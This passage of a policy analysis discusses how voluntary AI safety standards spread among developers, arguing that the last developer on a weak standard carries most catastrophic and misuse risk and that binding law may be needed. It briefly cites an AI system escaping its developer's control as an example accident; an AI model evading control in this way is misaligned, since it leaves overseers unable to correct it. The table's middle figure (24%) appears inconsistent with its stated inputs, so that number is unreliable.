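Even a successful cascade may leave a developer out. In the six-developer example, a cascade can convert everyone except F if F is committed to the weak standard. Steven Adler argues in *Don't rely on a "race to the top"* (2025) that competition to be seen as safe can't replace minimum practices for everyone. Pressure to become safer doesn't guarantee that every developer acts safely. Meta, for example, published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did.

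How much it matters that some developers keep the weaker standard depends on the risk. Biased decisions, bad advice and ordinary product failures do harm roughly in proportion to the number of people who use a model. If five of six developers, with 95% of the users between them, adopt the strict standard, most users benefit and the sixth developer does limited damage.

Serious accidents are different because one may be enough to harm everyone. Suppose a developer with a strict standard has a 1% chance of causing such an accident in a year, one with a weak standard has a 20% chance, and the accidents are independent.

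| Developers using the strict standard | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Five of six | 24% |
| All six | 6% |

The first five developers to adopt the stricter standard remove most of the risk of an accident, such as one that could occur if an AI system escaped its developer's control. Most of the remaining risk comes from the last developer to adopt.

The weakest adopter matters most when someone can choose which model to misuse. A person who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one sufficiently capable model with poor safeguards. If that person can find and use any of the six developers' models, strict standards at five of them add almost no protection. The same is true if a model is stolen or published and anyone can copy it. As Williams and colleagues noted, attackers may not find the weakest model, so the other developers' safeguards still have some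 value.

The last developer still on the weaker standard is dangerous only if its models are capable enough to cause harm. If it is a year behind the leaders and they adopt the strict standard, others have a year to prepare defences, such as fixing software flaws that its next model could exploit. If it is among the leaders, others get no such delay. For these risks, a law that binds the least careful of the capable developers may achieve more than voluntary adoption by several others, but binding a developer in another country may take an international agreement.
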